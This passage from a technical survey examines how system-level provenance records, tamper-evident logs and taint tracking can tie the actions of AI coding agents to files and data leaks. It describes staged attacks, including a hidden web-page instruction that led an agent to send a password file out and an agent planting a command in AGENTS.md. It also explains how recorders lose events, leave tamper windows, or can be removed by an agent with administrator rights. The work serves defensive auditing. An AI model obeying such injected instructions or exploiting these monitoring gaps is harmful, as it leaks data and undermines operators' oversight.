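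Agent-Warden recovered the complete chain in all 30 runs of each of four configurations, which combined two ways of storing the markers with two types of processor. However, Cui and colleagues had scripted the actions in advance and knew which graph to expect. The 120 successes show that the software follows its rules consistently, but not how it would handle actions that a model chose freely or how many false links it would make on a busy machine.

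Agent-Warden's overhead result is stronger. Cui and colleagues repeated a cycle of starting processes and writing, reading and renaming files 1,000 times. Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time, depending on the machine and the storage method. The 0.2% figure is indistinguishable from zero because its standard deviation was 1.2 percentage points. This workload is closer to ExecWeave's tasks than AgentSight's workload is, so the low overhead supports the view that snapshots, rather than system recording in general, caused most of ExecWeave's overhead.

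#### What the marker misses and what it adds

Agent-Warden doesn't record network connections. In the running example, it would link the agent to the upload service but not record that the service sent anything to an outside address. It also misses data that programs exchange through pipes or shared memory, and files that a program accesses by mapping them into its memory. It doesn't capture file reads and writes made through io_uring either, a newer Linux interface that some fast programs use.

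In the version that attaches markers to the kernel's own records, a file's marker lasts only while the kernel keeps that file's record in memory. A restart removes the marker, and a shortage of memory can too. In the test, a process tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended, and Agent-Warden still linked the attempt to the agent. A scheduled attack might wait much longer, for hours or days.

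The fourth rule can create false links, since a parent gets the marker even if it ignores everything its child produced. Cui and colleagues accept this because agents often start short-lived helper processes, and losing one could break the chain. The marker also sometimes goes to the wrong parent. If a process's original parent has already ended, Linux assigns the process a new parent, which may be the program that manages the machine's background services.

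A process also keeps its marker until it exits, so a marked service that runs for weeks would produce the same dependency explosion as in an ordinary provenance graph.

### Carrying the conversation's label into the file

AgentLoupe addresses both problems. Like AgentSight, it reads the model's traffic at the encryption library. When it detects a new, independent prompt, it assigns a number to the resulting chain of exchanges with the model. That number then spreads from process to process and through files and network connections, much as Agent-Warden's marker does. An investigator who finds a suspicious process can use its number to go directly to the conversation.

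In the staged attack with the scheduled script, Bao and colleagues used 165 log entries to trace the path from the user's request to the attacker's connection. But all five exchanges with the model in that session had the same number, which identified the session as a whole, so an investigator would still have to read the conversation to find the exchange that produced the script.

A second test involved AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read when they start. In one session, an agent added an instruction to run a particular command in response to an ordinary request. In a later session, an agent read the file and ran the command. The sessions had separate process trees, and only the file connected them. AgentLoupe used the file to link the two chains of events.

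Bao and colleagues try to limit dependency explosion by giving each independent prompt a new number. If the agent has already read a file from an older chain, AgentLoupe records a cross-reference to that chain instead of merging the two. This keeps each chain small without discarding the possible influence. AgentLoupe is less precise elsewhere, because a process gets a file's label as soon as it opens the file, even if it reads nothing.

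AgentLoupe added 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7% to the running time of three tasks. With label spreading switched off, the figures were 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1%, so following effects with labels added more time than capturing the events. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses similar labels to block forbidden actions, reports an overhead of 1.9% for agent tasks and up to 8.4% for compiling the Linux kernel.

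Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's labels produce false links or miss true ones. Two successful cases show that the method can work across sessions and process trees, but they are too few to justify relying on it for an accusation.

### Is a wrong link worse than no link?

The links in these systems support different claims, even if a graph draws them all as arrows.

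| Method | What a correct record supports |
|---|---|
| AgentSight's matching | This event came from the agent's processes and fits this model reply |
| ExecWeave's matching | Only one recorded process fits this tool call |
| ExecWeave's lanes | This process ran in the lane opened for this tool call |
| One container per session | This event came from this session |
| Agent-Warden's marker | The agent could have influenced this process or file |
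| AgentLoupe's label | This conversation could have influenced this process, file or connection |

Only the lanes directly record that a particular call started a command. The matching methods infer this link, and the markers concern possible influence after the command has started. A shared identifier doesn't by itself prove causation. Wong and Chen note that two events can have the same request identifier, and so certainly concern the same request, without one having caused the other.

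Wong and Chen prefer a missing link to a wrong one, but for the end of a process, Cui and colleagues would rather add a false link than lose a true one. Each choice makes sense at a different stage of an investigation. During a search, a false link wastes time, while a missing link can end the search before it reaches the upload. When the investigator names the responsible agent, a false link can do real harm, and a marker that means "could have influenced" isn't sufficient evidence.

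A missing link can still mislead a reader, who may take it as a sign that the agent wasn't involved. An agent, or an attacker controlling one, could also create ambiguity on purpose by starting a decoy process with the same name as the real one. ExecWeave would then find two candidates and link neither.

ExecWeave makes this problem worse than necessary. It counts the cases in which several processes could match an action, but it doesn't add all of those candidates to the graph. If two processes could have come from the agent's "make test", it would be useful to record both process numbers and mark them as alternatives. An investigator can recover the missing candidates from ExecWeave's original event files, but only by noticing that they are missing and repeating the search.

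## How complete and trustworthy is the system record, and what does it cost?

Every method for tying events to an agent starts from what the operating system recorded, and advocates of kernel recording often describe that record as complete. Anand made the strongest claim in *Auditing MCP Tool Calls at the Kernel Level*, a June 2026 talk about servers that offer tools to AI agents: "Only the kernel sees everything. Always." *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI*, a guide to monitoring OpenAI's coding agent Codex, promises an "independent, tamper-resistant audit layer".

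A tool server's system calls reach the kernel even if a bug or a malicious instruction makes the server skip its own logging, but they aren't necessarily recorded. Anand's recorder covers only outgoing connections, file openings and program starts, and it discards events from processes that aren't handling a tool request. If a tool server had run "make test", the recorder would have captured Python opening the key file but discarded everything the upload service did, including its connection to the outside address.

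### What has to be sound

Even a recorder that covers every process produces a trustworthy record only under certain conditions:

- The kernel is intact, since it supplies the events.
- Nobody has altered the recorder or its settings.
- The agent can't use the account that loads the recorder and can remove it.
- The records reach another machine before anyone can delete them.

Kimm, Mishra and Sekar state in *Minding the Gap* that a compromised kernel makes every log produced on that machine untrustworthy. Mishra and Sekar accept a similar limit in *Sealing the Window*. Their system tries to protect only the records made before an attacker gained administrator rights, and it assumes that no attacker has those rights when recording starts or for a few seconds afterwards.

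Anand argues that a tool server can neither detect the recorder nor switch it off. That is reasonable if the server has only ordinary rights, which a company can ensure for its own servers. It is harder to ensure on a developer's laptop, where an agent that shares an administrator's login may be able to remove the recorder. The record then depends partly on the agent's good behaviour, which the investigator is trying to check.

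### Events lost under load

A kernel recorder copies each event into a buffer in memory, and a separate program writes the events from the buffer to disk. If events arrive faster than the program can handle them, the buffer fills and the recorder drops new events. Sekar and colleagues at Stony Brook University measured these losses by running programs that make a known number of system calls and counting how many reached the log.

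When a simulated mail server ran on a single processor core, CamFlow lost about 66% of events and a related eBPF recorder, ProvBPF, lost 98%. Sysdig, a widely used monitoring tool, captured everything only after the researchers slowed the mail server about threefold. Linux's own audit system lost nothing but slowed the mail server about eightfold. When the researchers used more cores, sysdig lost over 95% of events in the worst case. Tetragon and Tracee, two eBPF security tools, lost about 90% of the mail server's events.

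Other workloads are easier to record. Sysdig lost almost no events while the machine compiled the Linux kernel, because a compiler spends most of its time calculating and makes relatively few system calls. A coding agent's builds are probably more like this test than the mail server test. Tetragon and Tracee still lost a significant share of events during compilation, although their developers may not have designed them to log every system call.

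Even small losses matter, because one missing event can break a chain. In the "make test" example, the path from the harness to the outside address has six events. If a recorder loses each event with probability p, all six survive with probability (1 − p)⁶. That is 89% for a loss rate of 2%, 74% for 5%, and 0.15% for 66%. Real losses come in bursts, so these figures are only a rough guide.

#### How eAudit avoids most losses

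Sekar's group built eAudit to fix this. On their 12-core machine, adding a record to the shared buffer took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the program that empties it took about 2.9. A recorder that did both for every system call would take 3.7 microseconds per call and could handle about 270,000 calls a second, but a busy multicore machine can make millions.

eAudit therefore gives each core a small buffer of its own, which needs no coordination with the other cores. By default, it moves records to the shared buffer in batches of 100 and wakes the program after every eight batches. The cost per call falls to 0.8/100 + 2.9/800, or about 0.01 microseconds. For calls that attackers often use to gain more rights, such as starting a program, eAudit skips the wait and passes the record on immediately.

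eAudit's records are also much shorter. They averaged 17 bytes in the mail server test, compared with 175 for sysdig and 850 for Linux's audit system, while holding the same information about each call. For example, eAudit uses a single byte for the event type and writes only the part of the timestamp that changes often.

Sekar and colleagues found that eAudit lost no data in seven tests on up to 12 cores, including one that made about 17 million system calls a second. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on a 36-core virtual machine, and eAudit lost between 0% and 4.9% of its data. Sekar's group had warned that eAudit might need further changes for machines with more cores.

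eAudit used an average of 3.1% as much processor time as the workloads it recorded, but those workloads took about 18% longer to finish. Without three tests designed to make system calls as fast as possible, the slowdown was 5.8%. Anand reports less than 1% of processor time, and AgentSight's slowdown was about 3%, but both discard events from processes outside the agent or tool server. Much of their low cost comes from recording less.

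### Recorded events with missing or false connections

An event can reach the log and still be of little use. In February 2026, Kimm and colleagues examined TRACE's data from the fifth DARPA exercise, which they considered the most complete recording the programme had released. They found errors on a large scale:

| Problem in TRACE's data | Number |
|---|---|
| Files that the data doesn't identify | 158,850 |
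| Processes that the data doesn't identify | 11,600 |
| Files and pipes with no recorded reads or writes | 2.85 million |
| Possible paths through terminals and similar devices that carry no data between processes | About 4 billion |

Many files and processes go unidentified because the recorder started too late. A program gives a file's path when it opens the file, and the kernel returns a number that the program uses for every later read and write. If the recorder starts after the program opens the file, it records only the number. The same happens with processes that were already running.

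The files and pipes without reads or writes made up over 75% of all files in the data, and about 90% of them were pipes. TRACE probably identified pipes by the same kind of number, which programs can change, since so many programs are unlikely to have opened a pipe and never used it. The two ends of one pipe then look like two unrelated objects, and the link between the programs is lost.

Terminals cause the opposite error, a false link. Suppose one user's program writes text to a terminal and the user logs out. Another user then gets a terminal with the same name and types a command. The graph shows a file-like object that one program wrote and another read, so the first user appears to have influenced the second. The 4 billion false paths are a small share of the trillions in the data, but nearly every process uses such devices. With remote logins, the log can also miss a true link, because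 it may show a terminal as the source of data that came from a network address.

Events can also appear in the wrong order. The clocks on different cores can disagree by a hundred nanoseconds or more, and a new process may act before the recorder has logged its creation. A search that relies on timestamps can then reject a true cause. Kimm and colleagues counted these errors in eAudit's data but not in the DARPA data. Across three longer tests of eAudit, 2.21 million of 62.7 million events were out of order. eAudit also left 61% to 64% of processes unidentified, mostly because they were already running when recording began.

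The upload service in the "make test" example would be one of those processes. If the recorder had started with the agent, the log might show that process 880 sent data to an outside address, but not which program it was running.

#### Asking the kernel for the missing details

Improv, the proposed repair system, adds details to eAudit's records before writing them to disk. It looks up unidentified files and processes in the information that the running kernel makes available. It derives a stable identifier for each file, pipe and network connection from the kernel's data, so renaming or renumbering doesn't break the link. It also numbers all events from one shared counter and waits for both halves of a process's creation before adding the new process to the graph. It gives terminal input and output separate names.

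In the three longer tests, Improv identified every process and put every event in order. It failed to identify five of about 381,000 files and other objects. Average slowdown rose from 16.6% to 17.4%.

These results are encouraging, but they measure how often Improv found an answer, without checking that the answer was right. An answer could be wrong if a process ended and Linux reused its process ID before the lookup. The tests also didn't measure how many false terminal links Improv removed. The repair needs a running kernel, so it can't fix old recordings, including the DARPA data that many detectors use.

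### The delay before a record is safe

Someone with administrator rights can easily destroy records in a memory buffer by stopping the recorder before it writes them out. Researchers call the delay between an event and the safe storage of its record the tamper window. Mishra and Sekar timed three publicly known attacks that gain administrator rights and stop the recorder, and all three finished within 15 milliseconds.

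Existing recorders are much slower than that. On a busy machine, the tamper windows of Linux's audit system and sysdig ranged from about 1 to 10 seconds, and eAudit's was typically about 75 milliseconds. On an idle machine, eAudit's window averaged close to 10 seconds and sometimes approached 100 seconds, because each core emptied only its own buffer and an idle core might not do so for a long time. The original eAudit study, which Sekar also worked on, had estimated a window of about one millisecond.

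The correction matters for agents because a machine may be nearly idle while its agent waits for a model to respond, and records of the last command could stay in memory until the next command runs.

Mishra and Sekar's system, WinSeal, uses active cores and a background program to empty the buffers of idle cores. It then sends the records over an encrypted connection to a server where the sender can add records but can't change or delete them. At least 90% of the measured delays were below 5 milliseconds on both busy and idle machines. The average slowdown was 9.5%, compared with 8.4% for eAudit. HardLog, a system from 2022, limited the delay to 15 milliseconds for most events but needed a dedicated hardware device.

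This protection doesn't work while the network is down, because the records have to stay on the machine. A laptop may be offline for hours.

### Making changes to the log detectable

Tamper-evident logging lets an auditor detect changes to a log, but doesn't prevent them. It uses message authentication codes, which are short numbers computed from a record and a secret key. Someone who alters a record without having the key can't, in practice, produce the right code for it.

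Zhao and colleagues' system, Nitro, works as follows:

1. Before recording starts, the machine and the auditor share a secret key K₁ and a secret state S₁.
2. When record Mᵢ arrives, code inside the kernel computes its authentication code, G(Kᵢ, Mᵢ).
3. It combines this code with those of all earlier records into one running code: Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ G(Kᵢ, Mᵢ). The symbol ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ.
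4. It derives a new state, Sᵢ₊₁ = F(Sᵢ, 0), and a new key, Kᵢ₊₁ = F(Sᵢ, 1), and overwrites the old ones. F works in only one direction, so the new values don't reveal the old.
5. Later, the auditor repeats the calculation from K₁ and S₁ on the log as received. If the final code differs from the machine's, the log has changed.

An intruder who takes control after record 500 finds only the key for record 501 and can calculate later keys from it. The key for record 400 no longer exists on the machine, so the intruder can't alter that record and produce a matching code. Nitro also stores an encrypted copy of the running code from time to time, which helps the auditor find how much of a damaged log is still genuine.

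WinSeal gives each record its own code and sequence number, so if one record is lost, the auditor can still check the rest. Mishra and Sekar point out that Nitro can't tolerate such losses, so records lost in an ordinary overload could look like tampering. Nitro also keeps a separate running code for each core, so it doesn't protect the order of events across cores.

#### Performance

Older systems of this kind were too slow for busy machines. In Mishra and Sekar's tests, two of them slowed programs six- to tenfold on one core and about thirtyfold on eight. WinSeal's total slowdown was 15% with both remote storage and authentication codes. Mishra and Sekar put Nitro's overhead at 6%, but Nitro saves time by leaving records in memory longer. They estimate that an attacker has a thousand times as long to tamper with records in Nitro as in WinSeal.

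Signing can also make a log less complete. When Zhao and colleagues added authentication codes to eAudit without redesigning it, its losses rose from at most 4.9% to between about 10% and 52%. Nitro, which they designed for signing from the start, lost between 0% and 2.2%.

#### What the codes can't protect

A valid code shows that a record hasn't changed since the recorder signed it, but the recorder may still have missed events or identified the wrong file. For example, if a rule excluded the upload service from the log, the upload would be missing even though every code was valid.

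An intruder who controls the kernel has the current key and can sign false events, so the codes no longer authenticate new records. The intruder can also delete old records that haven't left the machine. An auditor would then know that evidence is missing, but not what it contained. A gap in WinSeal's sequence numbers could come from either an overload or a deletion, and Mishra and Sekar leave administrators to decide how to treat it.

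### What deployed tools record

The tools that companies and developers can install today record far less than eAudit does. Most are designed mainly to raise alarms or enforce rules, and secondarily to keep a history for investigators.

Falco is an open-source security tool that can watch system calls through eBPF. Its developers also offer Prempti, a version for coding agents that checks tool calls before they run. According to CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026), if an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti records the two commands but not what the program does. Prempti alone therefore provides only another tool-call log. CNCF recommends Falco's kernel recorder for capturing what the program does.

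Tetragon records the kernel events that its operator lists in a policy. In slides about monitoring automated software builds, Rice describes a mode in which Tetragon logs events that fall outside the policy. This helps an investigator notice unexpected events, but they also need the ordinary events, such as reading a build script, that connect one suspicious action to another.

The sample policy in *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI* logs file openings and outgoing connections only when Codex's own program makes them. In the "make test" example, Python opens the key file and the upload service makes the connection, so the policy would record neither. The guide suggests that such monitoring could assure a compliance officer that an agent made no connections to unapproved addresses. With this policy, that assurance would not cover the programs Codex started.

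logira is a small Linux tool made for agent runs. Its developer, writing as melonattacker, in *Show HN*, had been using coding agents with their permission prompts switched off and had no reliable way to know what they did. According to *logira* (2026), the tool's own description, it records program starts, file activity and network activity for one run. It identifies the run by its cgroup, which includes the agent's child processes but not the upload service. logira also stores its records on the same machine, which doesn't meet the condition that they leave quickly.

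| Recorder | Whose events it records | Python opens the key file | Upload service connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prempti | The agent's tool calls | No | No |
| Tetragon with the sample Codex policy | Codex's own program | No | No |
| logira | All processes in the run's group | Yes | No |
| eAudit | All processes | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" assumes that the recorder doesn't lose the event. Tetragon's operators could write a policy that covers every process and many more system calls. Sekar and colleagues tried something close to this, and their setup used six to seven times as much processor time as the programs it recorded. Zhao and colleagues note that neither Falco nor Tetragon makes its log tamper-evident.

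### How much storage a full record needs

In the first DARPA exercise, TRACE recorded 1.49 billion events over four days, or about 370 million a day, which is a realistic rate for a whole machine. When eAudit recorded a compilation of the Linux kernel, 27 million system calls took up 605 MB, or about 22 bytes each. At that size, 370 million events would take up about 8 GB a day. Compression reduced the compilation log to 178 MB, and the same ratio would reduce the daily total to about 2.5 GB.

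Busy servers need far more storage. Mishra and Sekar used a rate of 96,000 events a second for one of their tests. A mail server running at that rate all day would produce about 140 GB at 17 bytes per event, or about 7 TB with the 850-byte records of Linux's audit system.

Elastic's tool-call log grew by about 200 events per machine per day, so a full system record might contain nearly two million events for each one in that log. On 1,100 machines, the full record would add about 2.7 TB a day after compression.

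Operators can reduce storage by discarding repeated events. A version of Nitro that drops identical events within the same second removed about half of the redundant entries with ordinary programs and 88% in stress tests. Zhao and colleagues still recommend the full version where the integrity of the log matters most. Operators can also delete old records sooner. Thirty days of compressed records would take about 75 GB per machine, while six months would take about 440 GB. However, if an attacker had added a harmful build step five months ago, only the six-month record could help trace it.

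## Can provenance show that data was secretly sent out?

Even a complete, well-protected record of "make test" would show only a path from the key file to an outside address, not whether the key itself left the machine.

Proof of exfiltration, the unauthorised sending of data out of a system, has three parts:

- A program read protected data.
- That data, or something derived from it, went into an outgoing message.
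- The sender had no permission to send it to that destination.

*SafeFlow* (2026), which blocks harmful flows between cooperating agents, similarly defines exfiltration as a protected source, such as a password, combined with an external send. It uses a language model to point out relevant passages, but the model's explanation alone can't authorise a release.

No single record covers all three parts.

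| What must be shown | Most useful record | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A program read protected data | Operating-system events | A program can read a file without using it |
| The data went into the message | A copy of the message, or tracking of individual bytes | Without these, a provenance graph shows only a possible route |
| The sender had no permission | Transcript, permission decisions and the operator's rules on destinations | Approval of a command may not cover everything the command did |

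The three parts also have to concern the same data. An investigator might prove that Python read the key and that the upload service contacted an unapproved address, but this would not show that the key was sent out if the upload contained only test results.

Concealment is a separate matter. The agent that ran "make test" received a success message and may not have known that any program had read a key, so its failure to mention the key isn't evidence that it hid anything.

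### One test with a password file

AgentSight matches a model's replies with the system events that follow. Zheng and colleagues tested it on a staged data theft. They told a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's introductory file directed the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction to read the system's password file (/etc/passwd) and send it to a collection server. The instruction presented this as a necessary build step, and the agent complied.

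AgentSight recorded the whole chain, from the web page visit to the outgoing connection, and merged 521 events into 37. A second language model read the merged record, gave it a high-confidence attack score and concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task.

This was a fairly easy case because the agent itself issued the command that sent the file. Zheng and colleagues say AgentSight monitors system calls such as those that open files, start programs and connect to addresses. None of these shows what a message contained, so the evidence that this file went to that server probably comes from the command. If a build script had sent the file, as could happen with "make test", the model's messages would not have included that command.

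It is also only one case, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the second model would flag harmless sessions. That false-alarm rate matters because many ordinary builds read system files and contact servers. Harmless programs even read /etc/passwd to look up user names, and on modern Linux systems the file usually doesn't contain passwords.

### Why almost every file has a path to the network

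An agent that uses a remote model constantly sends text out, because each request to the model includes the conversation so far. Once a tool call returns a file's contents, later requests include them too. Sending the contents of private files to an outside company is therefore part of how such an agent normally works.

Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls. Each call reads 20 files, and the harness sends 3 requests to the model provider after each call. That gives 400 files and 60 requests, and an investigator could count the possible links between them in three ways.

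| Rule for linking files to requests | Calculation | Possible links |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore time | 400 × 60 | 24,000 |
| Link a file only to later requests | 20 × (60 + 57 + … + 3) | 12,600 |
| Link a file only to the 3 requests after its own tool call | 20 × 20 × 3 | 1,200 |

Checking time order removes 11,400 links. If the timestamps are right, no real link is lost, because a request can't contain a file that no program had yet read. The last rule, which treats each tool call as a separate unit, works for a browser or a web server but not for an agent, because the model's context carries data from one call to later ones. A file read in the first call may still be in the sixtieth request.

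The total of 1,200 can be close to the true number by coincidence. Many of the files that a command reads never reach the model. For example, a compiler may read 20 files and print one error message. Suppose that each call returns the contents of only 2 of its 20 files, and that the harness keeps the whole conversation. The number of true links is then 2 × (60 + 57 + … + 3), or 1,260, but only 120 connect a file to the requests straight after the call that read it. Splitting by tool call would miss the other 1,140 true links and include 1,080 false ones.

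An investigator could set aside all 60 requests because the operator had approved the model provider, but the model's replies can still carry information from earlier files into later commands. If the agent's twentieth call posts a comment on a public website, all 380 files from the first 19 calls have a possible path to that comment.

### Tracking individual bytes

Byte-level taint tracking can show whether a program actually passed data on. The tracker labels each byte the program reads from a protected file, then labels the result of any processor instruction that copies a labelled byte or calculates something from it. In the running example, it would label the key's bytes when Python read them and check whether any labelled bytes reached the report. This would easily distinguish a report that only copied the key from one that said "12 tests passed".

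Following every instruction is slow. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Rain*, put the usual slowdown at 10 to 20 times. Their system, RAIN, avoids this cost during normal work by recording first and tracking later:

1. While the machine runs, RAIN records system calls and everything else that could make a program behave differently a second time, such as incoming data, random numbers and the order in which threads run.
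2. After an alert, it searches the provenance graph for processes that could connect the protected files with the suspicious message.
3. It drops any pair of files in which a program read the first only after it had finished writing the second.
4. It replays the remaining processes from the recording, with taint tracking switched on.

A replay feeds the harness the replies it originally received, so the harness takes the same steps. This differs from giving the agent the same task again, when the model might make other choices.

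Ji and colleagues tested RAIN on a staged attack through a file-transfer add-on for Firefox. The add-on read several documents and sent data to the attacker, and the ordinary provenance graph linked every document to the attacker's site. RAIN found that the add-on had sent only one of them, a contract file. A search between a contract file and the attacker's server took about 51 minutes, including the replay of 34 of 720 process groups.

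Ji and colleagues ran 15 searches across five staged attacks. Between 29% and 91% of the links in the ordinary graph were false. After replay, 13 searches had no false links, and the other two had 13% and 23%. In those two, the tracker also followed labelled data when it affected a program's decisions, so it labelled too much. Ignoring such decisions would avoid this error but could miss a real leak, since a program can reveal something about a secret without copying any of it.

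#### The price of a replayable record

RAIN's developers also worked on THEIA, one of the recorders in DARPA's Transparent Computing programme. *THEIA* (Fazzini, 2017) compares an early version of the recorder, which recorded a whole virtual machine, with a later one that used RAIN's approach.

| | Early THEIA | RAIN and later THEIA |
|---|---|---|
| Running time while recording | 7.75 times as long as on an ordinary machine | 3.22% longer on processor tests, up to 50% longer on file and network tasks |
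| Byte-level tracking | About 40 to 300 times slower | Only during replay of selected processes |
| Storage | About 87 GB a day | About 4 GB a day |

The later version has low enough overhead that an operator could leave it running, at least on a desktop. But the prototype ran on 32-bit Linux, and Fazzini listed 64-bit support as future work, so the overhead may differ on the machines that agents use today.

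A replayable record also has to contain the data that programs received. In the running example, an investigator could use the record to recover the report as the upload service read it, even though a developer edited the file 15 minutes later. But the record would also contain the secret key, so someone who stole the record could get more than the original upload contained.

### Where byte tracking stops

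RAIN treats every computer except the one it records as a black box. *Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking* (Ji, Lee and colleagues) extends the method to several machines, which would help if a company recorded all of its own servers. But an investigator normally can't record what happens on a model provider's machines, and Wong and Chen also say that a local recorder can't observe remote model processes.

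Suppose an agent reads a confidential sales forecast, and the harness sends it to a remote model. Twenty steps later, the model writes a public comment saying that the company expects a weak spring. Every byte of the comment reached the harness from the provider, so the tracker would correctly label the provider as the source but would lose the forecast's label. Replay wouldn't restore that label, because RAIN would feed the harness the recorded reply without reproducing how the model wrote it.

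Recording inside the model would not be enough either. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), researchers don't yet know how to calculate precise labels for a model's output. The safe assumption is that the output carries all the labels of its inputs. After a few steps, nearly every item has every label, a problem known as label explosion. It resembles dependency explosion in a provenance graph, but dividing the work into smaller units doesn't solve it when the model really has read everything.

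*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to narrow the labels. The method estimates which messages influenced a reply, then asks the model to write the reply again using only those messages, so the new reply can safely have fewer labels. This helps a running agent, but an investigator can't use it to remove a label from a message the agent has already sent.

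### Labels that record who may read what

Other recent systems accept that they can't see inside the model and attach labels to the data around it. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built FIDES, an agent planner that does this. Its confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read an item. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, the label for text derived from both is:

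{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Before a tool sends the text, FIDES checks that every recipient belongs to this set. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls this a permitted-flow policy. FIDES also keeps an integrity label, which tracks who could have written an item, and can require that only trusted material influence an important action. If an operator kept these labels and the check results, an investigator would have direct evidence of whether an action was permitted, which a provenance graph lacks.

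In a simple version of this design, one confidential document restricts everything the agent does afterwards. FIDES instead puts the document in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. If the agent needs a fact from the document, a second model without tools can read it and answer in a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer, for example, can reveal only one bit of information.

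With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every hidden-instruction attack in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. Using OpenAI's o1 model, it also completed 16% more tasks than a simpler planner under enforced rules. This is good evidence that labels can prevent leaks through well-defined tools.

The result of a shell command is harder to label than the result of an email tool. FIDES gives a tool's result the combined label of everything the tool might have read, and a shell command such as "make test" might read almost any file on the disk. Its result would need a label strict enough for all those files, or the label could be wrong.

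#### Labels in the operating system

ActPlane, by Zheng and colleagues, attaches labels to the processes, files and connections themselves, so it can also cover programs that a shell starts. The researchers collected rules from the instruction files of 64 software projects, and one was "Data read from .env must not reach the network." A .env file often holds passwords and keys. Enforcing this rule requires a record of earlier events, because neither the read nor the later connection breaks it on its own.

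ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents. Once a process has read the .env file, its label means that its later messages might contain the secret. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that Agent-Warden's markers have the same limit. A label or marker is a sensible basis for blocking a connection, but weak evidence that a leak occurred. If the harness itself read the file, a strict blocking rule would also cut the agent off from its remote model.

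*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes another problem with inherited labels. The paper looks for a way to let a compiler use part of a research program while keeping the agent from reading it. In one kernel-level system, the compiler inherits the agent's label because the agent starts it, so the build works only if the operator makes an exception for the compiler. But the agent can read what the compiler prints, so the exception gives it a new way to get at the protected code.

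#### One label or many?

*AgentKernel* (2026) compares giving a whole session one label with labelling each item in an agent's memory. A session label can't miss a flow within the session, but it gives a harmless note the same label as a password. Item labels are more useful, although they miss a flow if the system gets an item's sources wrong. AgentKernel uses item labels and relies on separate limits in the kernel if the labels fail.

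*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. These estimates could help an investigator decide which of 380 files to examine first, but their error rate would have to be known before anyone could use them to support an accusation.

### Comparing a message with what the agent read

If the text of an outgoing message survives, an investigator can search it for protected data. An exact copy is easy to find, but a model may have reworded the data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a checker that receives both the outgoing text and the records the agent may have used. It can look for paraphrases, selective deletions and coded references, which a checker with only the outgoing text could easily miss.

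Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present a similar method for completed runs. Their system, NeuroTaint, starts from an agent's log and builds a graph that also connects separate sessions through the agent's stored memory. For each sensitive action, it looks for traces of earlier sources in this order:

1. a unique marker that NeuroTaint added to the source when the agent read it
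2. a shared run of text
3. similar meaning, measured by comparing numerical representations of the two texts
4. similar meaning in one part of a long document

If NeuroTaint finds nothing, it has a language model judge whether the agent would still have acted the same way without the source. This last step is for sources that influenced an action without appearing in it, such as a web page with instructions on where the agent should send its results. Both the judgment and its confidence score are the model's own estimates.

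Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which were designed to include a flow from a source to an action. It missed 13 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200 scenarios. A FIDES-style baseline missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms. Rewritten content was the hardest category, and NeuroTaint found 75 of its 85 flows. It found all 60 flows that left an exact marker or a shared run of text.

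The comparison exaggerates NeuroTaint's advantage. Cai and colleagues designed both NeuroTaint and the benchmark, and 40 of the baseline's misses came from four agent frameworks on which it raised no alarms. FIDES was also built to block risky actions, and a possible path is often enough reason to block one.

The scores are limited evidence about detecting leaks, because most of the scenarios concern untrusted text that influences an action, while an exfiltration case starts from protected data. The benchmark also counts flows that its designers intended, even if they never happened. When Cai and colleagues used two newer Claude models as the agent, NeuroTaint's detection rate fell from 94% to between 52% and 55%, probably in part because those models refused to carry out some attacks.

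Even an 8% false-alarm rate would be a burden for a company that audited every session, because 1,000 harmless sessions would produce 80 false alarms. The real rate might be lower, since the benchmark includes harmless cases that closely resemble leaks, but this test doesn't show whether it is. NeuroTaint is probably best used to choose messages for a person to read.

### Approved destinations, encryption and timing

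A list of permitted destinations helps establish whether a transfer was authorised, but it isn't enough on its own. An operator may allow an agent to publish its work on a code-hosting site without allowing it to publish customer records there. An approved service may also have many users, and a network address doesn't identify which of them received the data. In one 2026 agent incident, even a package cache was used as a message board.

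When a message is encrypted, a recorder on the network can capture only its destination, the time and the amount of data. A recorder on the machine may be able to copy the text before encryption, as AgentSight does with some agents. Byte-level tracking can also follow data through a program that encrypts it, if that program runs on a recorded machine. If neither record exists, the recipient may have the only readable copy.

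Information can also leave through the timing or size of messages, without appearing in their contents. Costa and colleagues exclude both from FIDES's guarantee, along with anything an observer could infer from the order of an agent's tool calls. Ji and colleagues exclude hidden channels from RAIN. If a search with either method finds no leak, that result therefore applies only to the ordinary ways of sending data.

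### Which cases can an investigator settle?

The case is strongest when a recorded copy of the message contains the protected data and the operator's rules clearly forbid the destination. Provenance can then show which program read the data and what route the data took. Without a readable message, a replay can support the same finding if it shows labelled bytes entering the outgoing data.

Provenance can also help show that no leak occurred. If a complete record shows that no program read a file, the agent couldn't have taken data from that file during the recorded period. An investigator would still have to check for copies elsewhere, including in the agent's memory from earlier sessions.

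The graph neither proves nor rules out that "make test" secretly sent data out. It does narrow the possible sources from a whole disk to a few files, and it identifies the relevant upload. To learn more, an investigator would need the report as it was at 14:25, a replayable record, or a copy from the machine that received it.

If a remote model read a protected file and later wrote something similar in its own words, the similarity could come from that file, from another document or from the model's general knowledge. Neither a longer system log nor a byte-level replay of the harness would show which.

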